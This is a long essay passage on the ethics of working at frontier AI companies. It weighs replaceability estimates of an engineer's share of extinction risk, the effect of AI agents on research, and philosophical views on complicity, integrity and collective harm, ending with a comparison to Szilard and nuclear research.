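For illustration, suppose *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, so that *r* is 0.75, and the replacement is 80% as productive as the engineer. The engineer's marginal contribution is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40% of her nominal contribution.

Suppose that 50,000 people work on frontier AI, that together they add 10 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and that the risk rises in proportion to labour. Each person's nominal share is 10% divided by 50,000, or 2 in a million. The engineer keeps 40% of that, which is 8 in 10 million. Across 8 billion people, that is about 6,400 expected deaths.

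Under these assumptions, there is roughly a 1 in 1.25 million chance that her work makes the difference between extinction and survival, and otherwise it kills nobody. The figure of 6,400 is an average over those two outcomes, so it doesn't mean that 6,400 people will die because of her.

The labour market assumptions matter less than one might expect, unless replacement is nearly perfect:

| Labour market | *r* | Replacement's productivity | Share that remains | Expected deaths |
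| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold hiring | about 0 | 80% | about 100% | about 16,000 |
| Equal elasticities | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 9,600 |
| *S* = 3, *D* = 1 | 0.75 | 80% | 40% | 6,400 |
| Fixed number of posts | 1 | 80% | 20% | 3,200 |
| Fixed number of posts | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Changing other inputs can alter the estimate much more. If only 5,000 people do work that matters, the engineer's 6,400 becomes 64,000. If the field adds 0.1 percentage points of risk rather than 10, the 6,400 becomes 64. The figure also covers an average worker's entire contribution, so someone who leaves halfway through accounts for about half of it. Few workers have an average effect. 80,000 Hours told readers in 2023 that they probably wouldn't have much impact, good or bad, when just starting out. Someone who finds a better way to train every future model could have as much effect as hundreds of colleagues.

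### The benefits get the same discount

A replacement who would do most of the harm anyway would also do most of the good. Suppose those 50,000 people together bring superintelligence forward by ten years. The engineer's share, multiplied by the same 40%, is about 42 minutes. Roughly 4,800 people die worldwide in that time. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, her work has an expected benefit of 4,800 lives, compared with the 6,400 deaths.

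Like the earlier calculation about a year's delay, this one uses generous estimates of the benefits and leaves out future generations. The discount for replaceability reduces the benefits and harms by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The work does more harm than good if it adds more risk than the break-even rate from the earlier calculation, 0.75 points per year of acceleration. Here it adds 10 points for ten years' acceleration, or one point a year, so the harms are larger. With a replacement rate of 99%, both the benefits and harms attributed to the engineer would be smaller, but the engineer would reach the same verdict.

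Replaceability can therefore make a harmful job less harmful, but it can't by itself make the job beneficial. The engineer has to differ from her replacement in something besides productivity for that to happen. She might donate most of her salary where he would not, which is the basis of MacAskill's moral argument for taking some controversial jobs. She might also object to a reckless training run that he would have accepted. 80,000 Hours expected few staff to influence specific decisions unless they were very senior, but thought a good employee could become part of an organisation's "conscience".

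### If the race sets the risk

The example's least secure assumption is that risk rises in proportion to labour. Relaxing it requires one more number, *e*, the percentage by which risk rises when the field's labour rises by 1%. The example assumes *e* is 1. The engineer's 6,400 expected deaths should be 6,400 × *e*, and the 4,800 lives on the other side need a similar correction.

There is some reason to think *e* is below 1, because AI research needs computing power as well as people. Kwa (2026), writing at the evaluator METR, uses a rough model in which research speed depends on effective labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, so 1% more labour makes progress about 0.55% faster. If risk rises in proportion to speed, the engineer's figure falls to about 3,500. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that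 researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, which implies a power of about 0.43 and a figure of around 2,800. Both estimates are for making existing researchers faster. Adding people probably helps less, because they have to coordinate and share the same chips.

A stronger claim is that labour hardly affects the danger, because the race between companies determines it. Suppose each company releases a model as soon as a rival is about to, and uses any lead it has for testing. If the engineer helps her company finish sooner, it may simply test for longer and release on the same date. Or suppose the supply of chips determines when anyone can train a dangerous model. In either case *e* could be near zero, and then the 6,400 deaths and the 4,800 lives would be near zero too. Neither her work in a pretraining job nor her refusal to take one would then make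 much difference to the world.

Competition between companies doesn't establish that *e* is zero. It can explain why every company works as fast as it can, but how fast that is still depends on the number and skill of its staff. For *e* to be zero, something other than labour has to determine how long development takes.

A race can even push *e* above 1. If rivals respond to a company's success by hiring more staff and cutting tests, a good engineer at that company speeds up the rivals' work too. Ideas also spread between companies, so an improvement made at a careful company can help a careless one. Epoch AI judged in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

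So the estimate ranges from zero to several times the original, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured. Zero seems hard to defend as the central guess, because companies pay researchers enormous sums, presumably because they believe researchers make their models better sooner.

### When harm comes only past a threshold

In the example, the pay rise that draws in a replacement is 1 part in 200,000, or $2.50 a year on a salary of $500,000. Nobody would leave a career in finance for that, and no company would change its hiring plan over it, so the derivation can look like nonsense.

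80,000 Hours answers that firms adjust in steps. A company might ignore small changes in the labour market until they add up to, say, 1% of its costs, and then revise its plans all at once. Most people who join or leave the market have no effect, but the person who triggers a revision has a large effect. If it takes 1,000 extra workers to trigger a change and nobody knows which worker will trigger it, each has on average a thousandth of the effect.

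Extinction is a threshold of the same kind, with far more at stake. Suppose superintelligence kills everyone if it arrives before researchers know how to control it, and is safe if it arrives afterwards. Bringing it forward by 42 minutes then matters only if researchers would have found the solution in those 42 minutes. If each year's acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, the chance of that is 1% × 42 minutes / 1 year, or 8 in 10 million, the same as in the smooth calculation.

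They agree because the engineer doesn't know where the threshold lies. If she knew that safety research needed another fifty years and superintelligence was five years away, her 42 minutes would almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone survived, and would only bring the catastrophe forward slightly. Her 42 minutes would matter far more than average if she knew that the two would arrive at almost the same time. To discount the estimate, she needs evidence that the threshold is a long way off in one direction or the other. Pointing out that her contribution is small isn't enough, because the sum already includes that. Someone at a frontier company may have a little of the evidence she needs.

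### The same discount for safety researchers

A safety researcher who thinks capabilities staff are replaceable should expect to be replaceable too. In MacAskill's example, a charity worker's job does good, but her replaceability reduces the difference she makes by nine tenths.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 safety researchers together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each researcher's nominal share is 80,000 expected lives saved. With an *r* of 0.75 and a replacement who is 80% as good, that share falls to 32,000. If instead the company has a fixed number of safety posts and the runner-up is 90% as good, it falls to 8,000.

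Two things could make the discount smaller. First, people who want to work on safety for moral reasons don't leave the field when pay dips, so *S* may be low. 80,000 Hours uses this argument about charities, and guesses that one more charity worker creates between half a job and a whole one. Second, the rejected runner-up may do safety research at an independent group instead, so the good they do isn't lost. If these bring *r* down to 0.5 and the runner-up is 90% as good, the researcher keeps 55% of the nominal share, or 44,000 expected lives.

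But 80,000 Hours also described jobs at leading AI companies as potentially "extremely competitive". An applicant who narrowly beats someone equally able and worried about safety adds little safety research by taking the job. The applicant adds more when the company creates the job because that person is available, or has struggled for months to fill it.

Even a heavily discounted safety job can look better than a capabilities job in these calculations, but only because the example assumes that 1,000 people can remove a percentage point of risk. If most company safety work merely enables further scaling, as Rogero claims, a safety researcher's nominal share could be negative. Being replaceable would then reduce the harm they add by taking the job.

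### Do individuals matter less now that AI does some of the research?

A researcher who leaves might be replaced partly by AI agents, not just by another person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in its November edition, estimated how often the company's agents finished delegated research tasks with no human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the gain may come from choosing suitable tasks.

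In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent work per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers regard their least valuable colleagues as replaceable.

The formula may overstate the engineer's contribution when companies can use agents in place of people. Their hiring then becomes more sensitive to pay, which raises *D* and lowers *r*. Under the formula, her contribution grows because fewer humans replace her, but this leaves out the work agents may do in a post that no human fills. If *D* rises from 1 to 3 in the example, *r* falls to 0.5. If agents also do 80% of the engineer's work whenever the company leaves her post empty, human replacements offset 40% of her contribution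 and agents offset another 40%. She is left with 20%, half her original share, and the expected deaths attributed to her fall from 6,400 to 3,200.

This overstates the effect if the agents' computing power would otherwise have done something equally useful, and compute does move readily between uses. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example from August, when the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Astra's share of the chips used for reinforcement learning experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers put other models on the freed chips and made up about 85% of the drop. When a researcher leaves, colleagues should likewise take over the chips, and the company loses the leaver's judgement about how to use them.

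Growth in compute also speeds up research far more than any one person can. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which in his model speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 each year with no change in staff. Matching that with labour alone would take an effective workforce about two and a half times as large. Spending on compute is rising too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

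But agents also make each remaining person more productive. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job and the other half got no faster, output per researcher rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. He lowers this to roughly 2.5 to allow for padded or barely useful code, and notes that others at METR disagree. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, some with Anthropic's Fable 5 and others with its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight.

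If all 50,000 people become 2.5 times as productive, the engineer still supplies one part in 50,000 of the human labour, but the whole enterprise moves faster. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If both figures are right, taking the AI away would cut the present pace by about 40%, far more than losing any one employee would.

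Whether automation makes a particular researcher matter less depends mostly on which tasks they do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Someone whose job is to watch training runs is already fairly replaceable. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken because so few people came. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. People who do those tasks well may matter more while those bottlenecks last.

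Choosing which ideas to pursue seems to be one of those tasks. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff still complained about the agents' research judgement, and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

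## Whether the work can be wrong if someone else would do it

A frontier company that loses an engineer probably also loses a little progress, so "someone else would do it" is seldom entirely true. But suppose an engineer turns down a pretraining job, somebody equally able takes it, and the same models come out on the same dates. If only outcomes matter, accepting the job would have been no worse than refusing it. Many people feel that accepting would still have been wrong, and philosophers have spent half a century trying to explain why, often with weapons scientists as their examples.

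### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a fictional chemist named George, who is in poor health and has a family to support and few job prospects. A laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, his family will suffer and the job will go to a rival without scruples, who will pursue the research with far more zeal. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, would tell him to accept.

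Williams objected to how utilitarians reach that answer. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make his life his own, but utilitarians count it as only one want among everybody's. The rival's enthusiasm strongly affects the total because it makes the results of refusing so much worse, so George has to work on weapons because another man is keen to. Someone who always decided this way would be, in Williams's words, "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and whatever act the total favoured (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, 2006). He would carry out other people's initiatives and have none of his own. This is called the integrity objection, where "integrity" means wholeness rather than honesty or high principle.

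Williams didn't offer this as a proof that George should refuse. In a companion story, soldiers are about to execute twenty captives, but will free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but complained that utilitarians find the answer too obvious. His objection didn't depend on any act being forbidden whatever its consequences. Nor did he want utilitarians to count integrity as one more good, so that George's misery in the job might change the answer. Williams thought the argument was already over once George was prepared to treat his convictions as a source of discomfort to weigh against other harms.

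The objection applies to fewer frontier AI researchers than people who cite George tend to hope. It explains why "they'd only hire someone else" needn't settle the matter for somebody who has spent years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, but it gives a colleague whose deepest commitment is to building superintelligence no reason to refuse. MacAskill points out that many people choosing a career haven't formed deep moral commitments yet, and that a commitment can rest on a mistake. If a climate campaigner hates oil companies only because they damage the climate, and a job at one would let her reduce that damage, integrity gives her no reason to turn it down. George also has commitments to his family, and it would be odd to admire his integrity if he ignored them.

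### Small shares and no share at all

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) examines this excuse in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He gives the example of a scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover worries about how much this would excuse, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber.

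Glover thinks people usually can't excuse an act by saying it makes little difference, which is a separate claim from saying it makes none. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later come to feel guilty about harming people. Nobody notices the loss of a single bean, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if nobody could detect that fraction. So an engineer can't excuse herself by saying that she speeds up the field by only 42 minutes.

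Glover's example of the bandits and the beans doesn't settle the case where someone else would step in. A bandit who stays at home saves a hundred beans only if no other bandit takes his place. For that case, Glover looks at side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something useful elsewhere, which his replacement might not have done if he hadn't got the job. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting fired, he has to deceive people every day, and that habit is hard to confine to work.

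Glover admits that side effects can favour accepting the job. His example is an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. Most pretraining engineers have much better alternatives, so the excuse is weaker for them than for that scientist or for George.

Some people would refuse anyway. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but "not through me". Glover objects that other people may suffer so that those who refuse can keep their hands clean. He imagines Jim refusing to shoot one person to save nineteen others. If Jim says he simply can't bring himself to do it, he shows an admirable trait that is too strong in him. If he says he has read an article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even though nineteen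 people will die, he doesn't look admirable.

But this objection works only if refusing leaves somebody else worse off. When an engineer's refusal really changes nothing, the only burden on others is that her employer has to recruit someone else. The benefits of her work would also have arrived without her, so the only reasons left for taking the job are her salary and her interest in the work. The more completely other people would replace her, the less it takes to make refusing the better choice, and even a weak reason against taking part could be enough.

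### What people do together

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies, so if people harm others only by making a difference, neither shooter harms him, which is absurd. On his account, the people who do the harm together are the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

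An engineer might reply that her case is different because both gunmen fired, while the person who would have replaced her has done nothing. That is a fair point about any one engineer, since someone else would take her job. It doesn't work for the whole field, because nobody could find another 50,000 equally good people to do frontier work. If all the engineers had declined, the models wouldn't exist yet.

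Parfit's test is hard to apply here because the refusal of any 20,000 of the engineers may have been enough to prevent the danger. In that case there is no single smallest group, so we can't tell which engineers belong to it. The natural fix is to count each engineer as a member of many groups that would have been large enough, but this makes it harder to judge how much any one of them has to answer for. Parfit gives good reason to think that people can be to blame for taking part in a harm even if their participation made no difference. His argument is less helpful for judging how bad it is to be one participant among thousands.

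### Complicity

The Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 is a standard case in the literature on complicity. Hundreds of planes took part and about 35,000 people died, and the outcome would have been much the same if any one pilot had not flown. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Christopher Kutz (2010) holds each bomber accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in the raid.

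Kutz's general principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, is that people are accountable for the harm or wrong they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". Accountability depends on a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in what a group is doing. Kutz applies this to an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into making land mines. Even if he dislikes the company's ends, he is complicit as long as he keeps working with it. Kutz also imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department for technology that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

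A pretraining engineer who says that she only cleans the data is in Miriam's position, since the company pays her to do that so it can build the model. Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on Miriam's psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would ask instead whether a person can coherently describe her job as harmless, given the rules and aims of the institution that defines the job. That test seems better for frontier companies, several of which openly say what they are trying to build.

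Kutz's principle may also spread responsibility too widely. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith imagines a man who clears picnickers from a park so that his workmates can play rugby. If he does it by kicking their plates and spitting in their salad, his workmates shouldn't have to answer for that, but on Kutz's account it seems they do. By the same reasoning, everyone at an AI company would answer for whatever any colleague does in pursuit of its goals.

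Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity more narrowly. In *On complicity and compromise*, a summary of their book of the same name, they define it as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong that is at least potentially causal (Lepora and Goodin 2017). The contributor needn't want the wrong to happen. In the book, Lepora and Goodin (2013) say that contributing knowingly is enough.

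How much blame someone deserves for this depends, according to Lepora and Goodin, on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* combines these in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility for doing so, and therefore no blame. Someone who acts freely and knowingly can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose at all. Responsibility and contribution each have several components, and this is roughly how a pretraining engineer fares on them if the danger is real and her company is wrong to impose it:

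| Factor | What makes participation worse | A pretraining engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Badness | The main wrong is graver | About as grave as a wrong can be |
| Voluntariness | Nobody forces the person to help | High, since she usually has other good jobs to choose from |
| Knowledge | The person knows, or should know, that she is contributing and that the project is wrong | She knows that she contributes. If she thinks the project is wrong, she has no plea of ignorance |
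| Centrality | The wrong probably couldn't happen without the contribution | Low if a replacement is ready |
| Proximity | Few later events or decisions separate the contribution from the wrong | Middling, because other people still have to finish, test and release the model |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo the contribution | Mixed. A company can delete a model, but it can't recall a method that has spread |
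| Repetition | The contribution is part of a pattern | High, since she helps with one model after another |
| Planning | The person helps to make the plan | Low for most engineers, high for research leads |
| Responsiveness | The person adjusts her work to what others are doing | High in a team that works closely together |
| Shared purpose | The person wants what the wrongdoer wants | She wants a more capable model, but not the danger |

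Whether someone else would do the work mainly affects how central a person's contribution is to the wrong. Lepora and Goodin define centrality as the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. If a training run can't go ahead until somebody does an engineer's job, and there is a 75% chance that somebody else would do it if she didn't, her contribution is necessary in 25% of cases. They also count a backup assassin as a contributor, even if the first assassin's bullet kills, because the first gun might have jammed.

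Centrality is only one of six components of contribution, and Lawford-Smith reports that Lepora and Goodin suggest averaging the six, with weights, on a scale from 0 to 100. If all six have equal weight and the engineer scores 60 on each, losing all her centrality to a perfect replacement lowers her contribution from 60 to 50. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such things precisely, but on this account a replacement reduces her blame without removing it.

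Disapproving of the danger doesn't absolve the researcher either. Lepora and Goodin regard disapproval of wrongdoing as the moral default, so it earns no credit, though approval would make things worse. This is a problem for people at frontier companies who say publicly that the work could kill everyone and keep doing it.

She might also be more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who contribute to a wrong from co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong itself and who each bear full responsibility for it. A getaway driver is a co-principal in a bank robbery. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* also counts consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people, but says that a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm only contributes to later harm. If the wrong is building the dangerous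 model, a pretraining engineer looks more like the consultants, because training the model is how the company builds it, while an electrician who wires the data centre looks more like the facial recognition researcher.

All of this applies only if the company is doing wrong. An engineer who thinks the risk is negligible, or that the benefits justify it, will say there is no wrong for her to be complicit in. Neither Kutz nor Lepora and Goodin show that she is mistaken about the risk.

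### MacAskill's defence

MacAskill defends people who take what he calls morally controversial jobs, such as some in the oil and arms industries, to give away most of their earnings. He doesn't extend this defense to "reprehensible" careers, and gives hit men, concentration camp guards, drug dealers and child traffickers as examples.

MacAskill begins with an altruistic engineer at an oil company. Carbon dioxide harms everybody in the world slightly, whoever emits it. If her replacement would have caused at least as many emissions, then nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill argues that if the world's poorest people understood the situation, they would all ask her to take the job.

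A financial trader whose speculation makes wheat prices swing is a harder case. She trades differently from the person who would have replaced her, so she harms different people, and some of them are worse off because of her. MacAskill replies that she doesn't intend this harm. If she does less of it than her replacement would have, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much or more, she is like a bomber who destroys a munitions factory to end a war sooner, knowing that some civilians will die. This can be right only if the good is much greater than the harm. MacAskill doesn't think it would be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

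Extinction would kill the same eight billion people whoever built the model. So if someone equally good would fully replace an engineer who declined the work, no victim is worse off because she does it. This is a strong reply to the claim that she personally harms them. It fails if replacement is even slightly incomplete, because her work then puts everyone on Earth at slightly more risk, and she has to show that the good she does greatly outweighs that risk.

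Being replaceable also doesn't make a researcher less complicit. If a gang had a spare getaway driver, the one who drove left the bank's staff no worse off than they would have been, but he is still guilty of robbery.

MacAskill challenges anyone who objects to controversial careers to explain why two historical figures acted well. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels hated both capitalism and his job at a capitalist firm, but his wages paid for Karl Marx's research.

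According to Lepora and Goodin, contributing to a wrong can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. On that view, Schindler was right to be complicit in arming the Nazis. But he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than someone else would have. A pretraining engineer can't do that without deceiving her colleagues, and she would probably lose the job. If she does the job well, she increases the model's capability, which is what people are afraid of.

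Engels is closer to an engineer who gives most of her salary to people trying to stop the race. He took part in a system he thought unjust in order to pay for the campaign against it. But firms like his already existed all over Europe, while a frontier training run is supposed to produce something that has never existed and might kill everyone. To match Engels, the engineer would have to think that her donations do more to prevent the catastrophe than her work does to cause it. If she is good at pretraining, her donations would have to achieve a lot to outweigh her work.

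MacAskill's argument about intention is also weaker here, because the engineer intends to build the capable model, and nobody yet has a reliable way to remove the danger while keeping the capability. Strictly speaking, she still doesn't intend the harm, since she would gladly build the same model without the danger, just as the trader would gladly make the same money without disturbing the price of wheat.

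He takes seriously the worry that working among people with different values might corrupt a donor, and suggests publicly declaring an intention to give, or even making a legally binding commitment. Someone who joins an AI company to be a moral influence on it faces the same risk, but that intention is much harder to write into a contract.

### When the replacement would be worse

George's rival would do more harm in the weapons job than George would, and this changes the case. Suppose an officer thinks his orders to raid a village are unjustified, but if he refuses, a reckless colleague will lead the raid and hundreds of people will die instead of a handful. It seems too strict to say that he must refuse anyway. But suppose the orders are to massacre a thousand villagers, and his deputy would carry out the same massacre and also break somebody's finger. It would be grotesque to say that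 the officer must lead the massacre to prevent the broken finger.

A sensible view has to fit both cases, and some philosophers take a middle position. If a worse person would otherwise step in, an act that is normally wrong may become permissible, and eventually perhaps obligatory, as the difference between what the two people would do grows. However, morality never obliges anyone to commit the worst atrocities. The possibility of a worse replacement should also count for less when it is less certain.

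The act remains objectionable even when it is permissible, so whoever does it takes on duties. They should say publicly that it is wrong, do it in the least harmful way they can, and help compensate the victims. They should also work for rules that would keep the worse person out and so remove their own justification. And they can't use the argument at every opportunity. If George takes each promotion, collects his bonuses and then moves to a laboratory that makes even worse weapons, nobody should believe he is reluctant.

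An engineer who took these duties seriously would say openly that no company should be doing this work, support regulation that her employer lobbied against, and give away a good part of her pay. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have done a small part of this, since they asked for the means to slow down but didn't call their own work wrong. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the duty to compensate would have to become a duty to reduce the risk beforehand.

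The argument also works only if taking the worse person's place keeps them out. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, the Canadian company Talisman sold its share of an oil project in Sudan to an Indian company that was less open to such pressure. The Indian company couldn't have held that share while Talisman did. An engineer's post is similar, because her reckless rival can't have it while she does. But a careful company that trains a frontier model doesn't stop a careless one from training another, and it gives the careless one a competitor. A company that says "someone worse would build it" therefore needs a further claim, such as Karnofsky's, that its presence makes its rivals behave better.

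Even within a company, it isn't obvious what would make one pretraining engineer worse than another. George could do less damage than his rival by being less keen. An engineer who is as productive as her rival can claim only a better conscience, and she should be able to name an occasion when her conscience made a difference, or at least one when it plausibly would.

### If everyone reasoned this way

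People often answer the excuse that someone else would do the work by saying that if everyone reasoned this way, no one would ever stop. Glover found this answer weak, relying on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. Asking what would happen if every scientist worked on chemical weapons leaves out the relevant fact that someone else would take the job. The question has to be what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted such work whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise accept it. The answer to that question tends to be the same as the answer for one scientist.

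Ignoring what other people will do does not help either. A country that considered only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone, and its enemies might then destroy it.

Some decision theorists make a more careful version of this argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if both stop. But two people who reason in the same way will probably reach the same decision. Each might then do best to choose as if for both, and to follow the policy she would want everyone who reasons like her to follow, which is to stop.

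Carlsmith takes this seriously, but replies that some companies in the race, and some that might join it, hold beliefs and goals that suggest they would race regardless of what anyone else did. Their decisions don't depend on the same reasoning as his, so he can't influence them by following a policy of stopping. He grants that under some decision theories, it might be right to act on the policy these racers would adopt if they had better values, but he finds that less natural. So he doesn't think the policy argument shows that Anthropic should shut down on its own.

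This seems right as a reply about companies. It works less well for individual researchers, because many of the people who might replace a worried engineer are also worried engineers. Suppose Ana stays because Ben would take her job, and Ben would take it because somebody like Ana would if he didn't. If they reason alike, either both have a reason to do the work or neither does, and they can't settle which by citing what the other would do.

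The excuse is sound when the likely replacement is someone who wouldn't have declined for any moral reason. Otherwise the engineer should ask what would happen if everybody who thinks as she does declined. If 5,000 of the 50,000 people in the earlier example declined, the field would lose about 4% of its labour after partial replacement, and its progress would slow by about 2% on Kwa's model of research speed. That wouldn't stop the race, but even this slowdown would be lost if all 5,000 stayed because each thought one departure makes no difference.

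### Which forms of the excuse survive

A researcher who thinks a project is wrong can't justify a pretraining job on it by saying "It makes no difference whether I do it." If that is true, she can refuse without making anyone but herself worse off, and she avoids taking part in the wrong. It may still be an excuse that makes her less to blame, particularly if she is junior, follows other people's plans and has few alternatives.

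"Someone worse would do it" can justify taking a post, but only if the claim is about that particular post, there is evidence about who would otherwise fill it, and the person who takes it accepts the duties that come with doing something objectionable. It will seldom justify the work of a pretraining engineer who differs from the runner-up mainly in being better at making models capable.

The best of these justifications is that the job lets someone reduce the harm in a way their replacement wouldn't. It applies to Schindler, and to a safety researcher whose methods make models safer. Carlsmith warns that anyone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. A safety researcher therefore needs a specific reason to think their work will reduce the harm instead.

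The company's version of the argument is that a rival would build it, and whether that holds depends on what the rivals do. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and that it could then turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He also mentions a bad version, in which someone says that others will build it anyway and adds, "I want to be part of the action". Researchers can tell which version they hold by deciding in advance what news about the rivals would make them leave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project once he learned that Germany wasn't building one.

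## The comparison with nuclear research

Rotblat gave up working on the atomic bomb, but he didn't give up nuclear physics. As Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, he turned to its medical uses and spent the rest of his academic career in a medical college and hospital. Hardly anyone thinks he should have left the field altogether, and that reaction lies behind a common defence of frontier AI work:

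1. Research in nuclear physics and on dangerous pathogens can lead to catastrophe.
2. Working in those fields isn't wrong as such. People object to particular uses of the results, or to missing safeguards.
3. Frontier AI research is like those fields in every way that matters here.
4. So frontier AI research isn't wrong as such either. Any wrong lies in misusing the models or neglecting the safeguards.

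The dual-use defence takes its name from research that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. People who make it in online arguments usually say that we also want the benefits of chemistry and biotechnology, despite the dangers. Galliott and Forge (2021) discuss a version for military AI in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Galliott, who defends designing such weapons, points out that cars kill people, and that society regulates cars and drivers but doesn't prohibit new designs. In a blog post, Spicker (2026) sees a less comforting similarity between AI and the atom bomb, which is that a few researchers make decisions about uses they can't fully foresee or control.

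Critics mostly attack step 3. They say a civilian AI may be a hazard simply by existing, while turning a power station into a bomb takes further work.

A researcher can also accept all four steps and still conclude that the work is wrong now, if they think AI's safeguards are missing. Similarly, most people who accept nuclear reactors would still object to running one in the middle of a city without a containment building. The term "nuclear research" is also broad enough to cover both hospital isotopes, for which step 2 is plainly true, and hydrogen bombs, about which physicists disagreed bitterly.

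### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In the 1930s Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Some also suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

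News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Physicists needed to know whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others in a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Lambert and Hubinger disagree about AI in much the same way.

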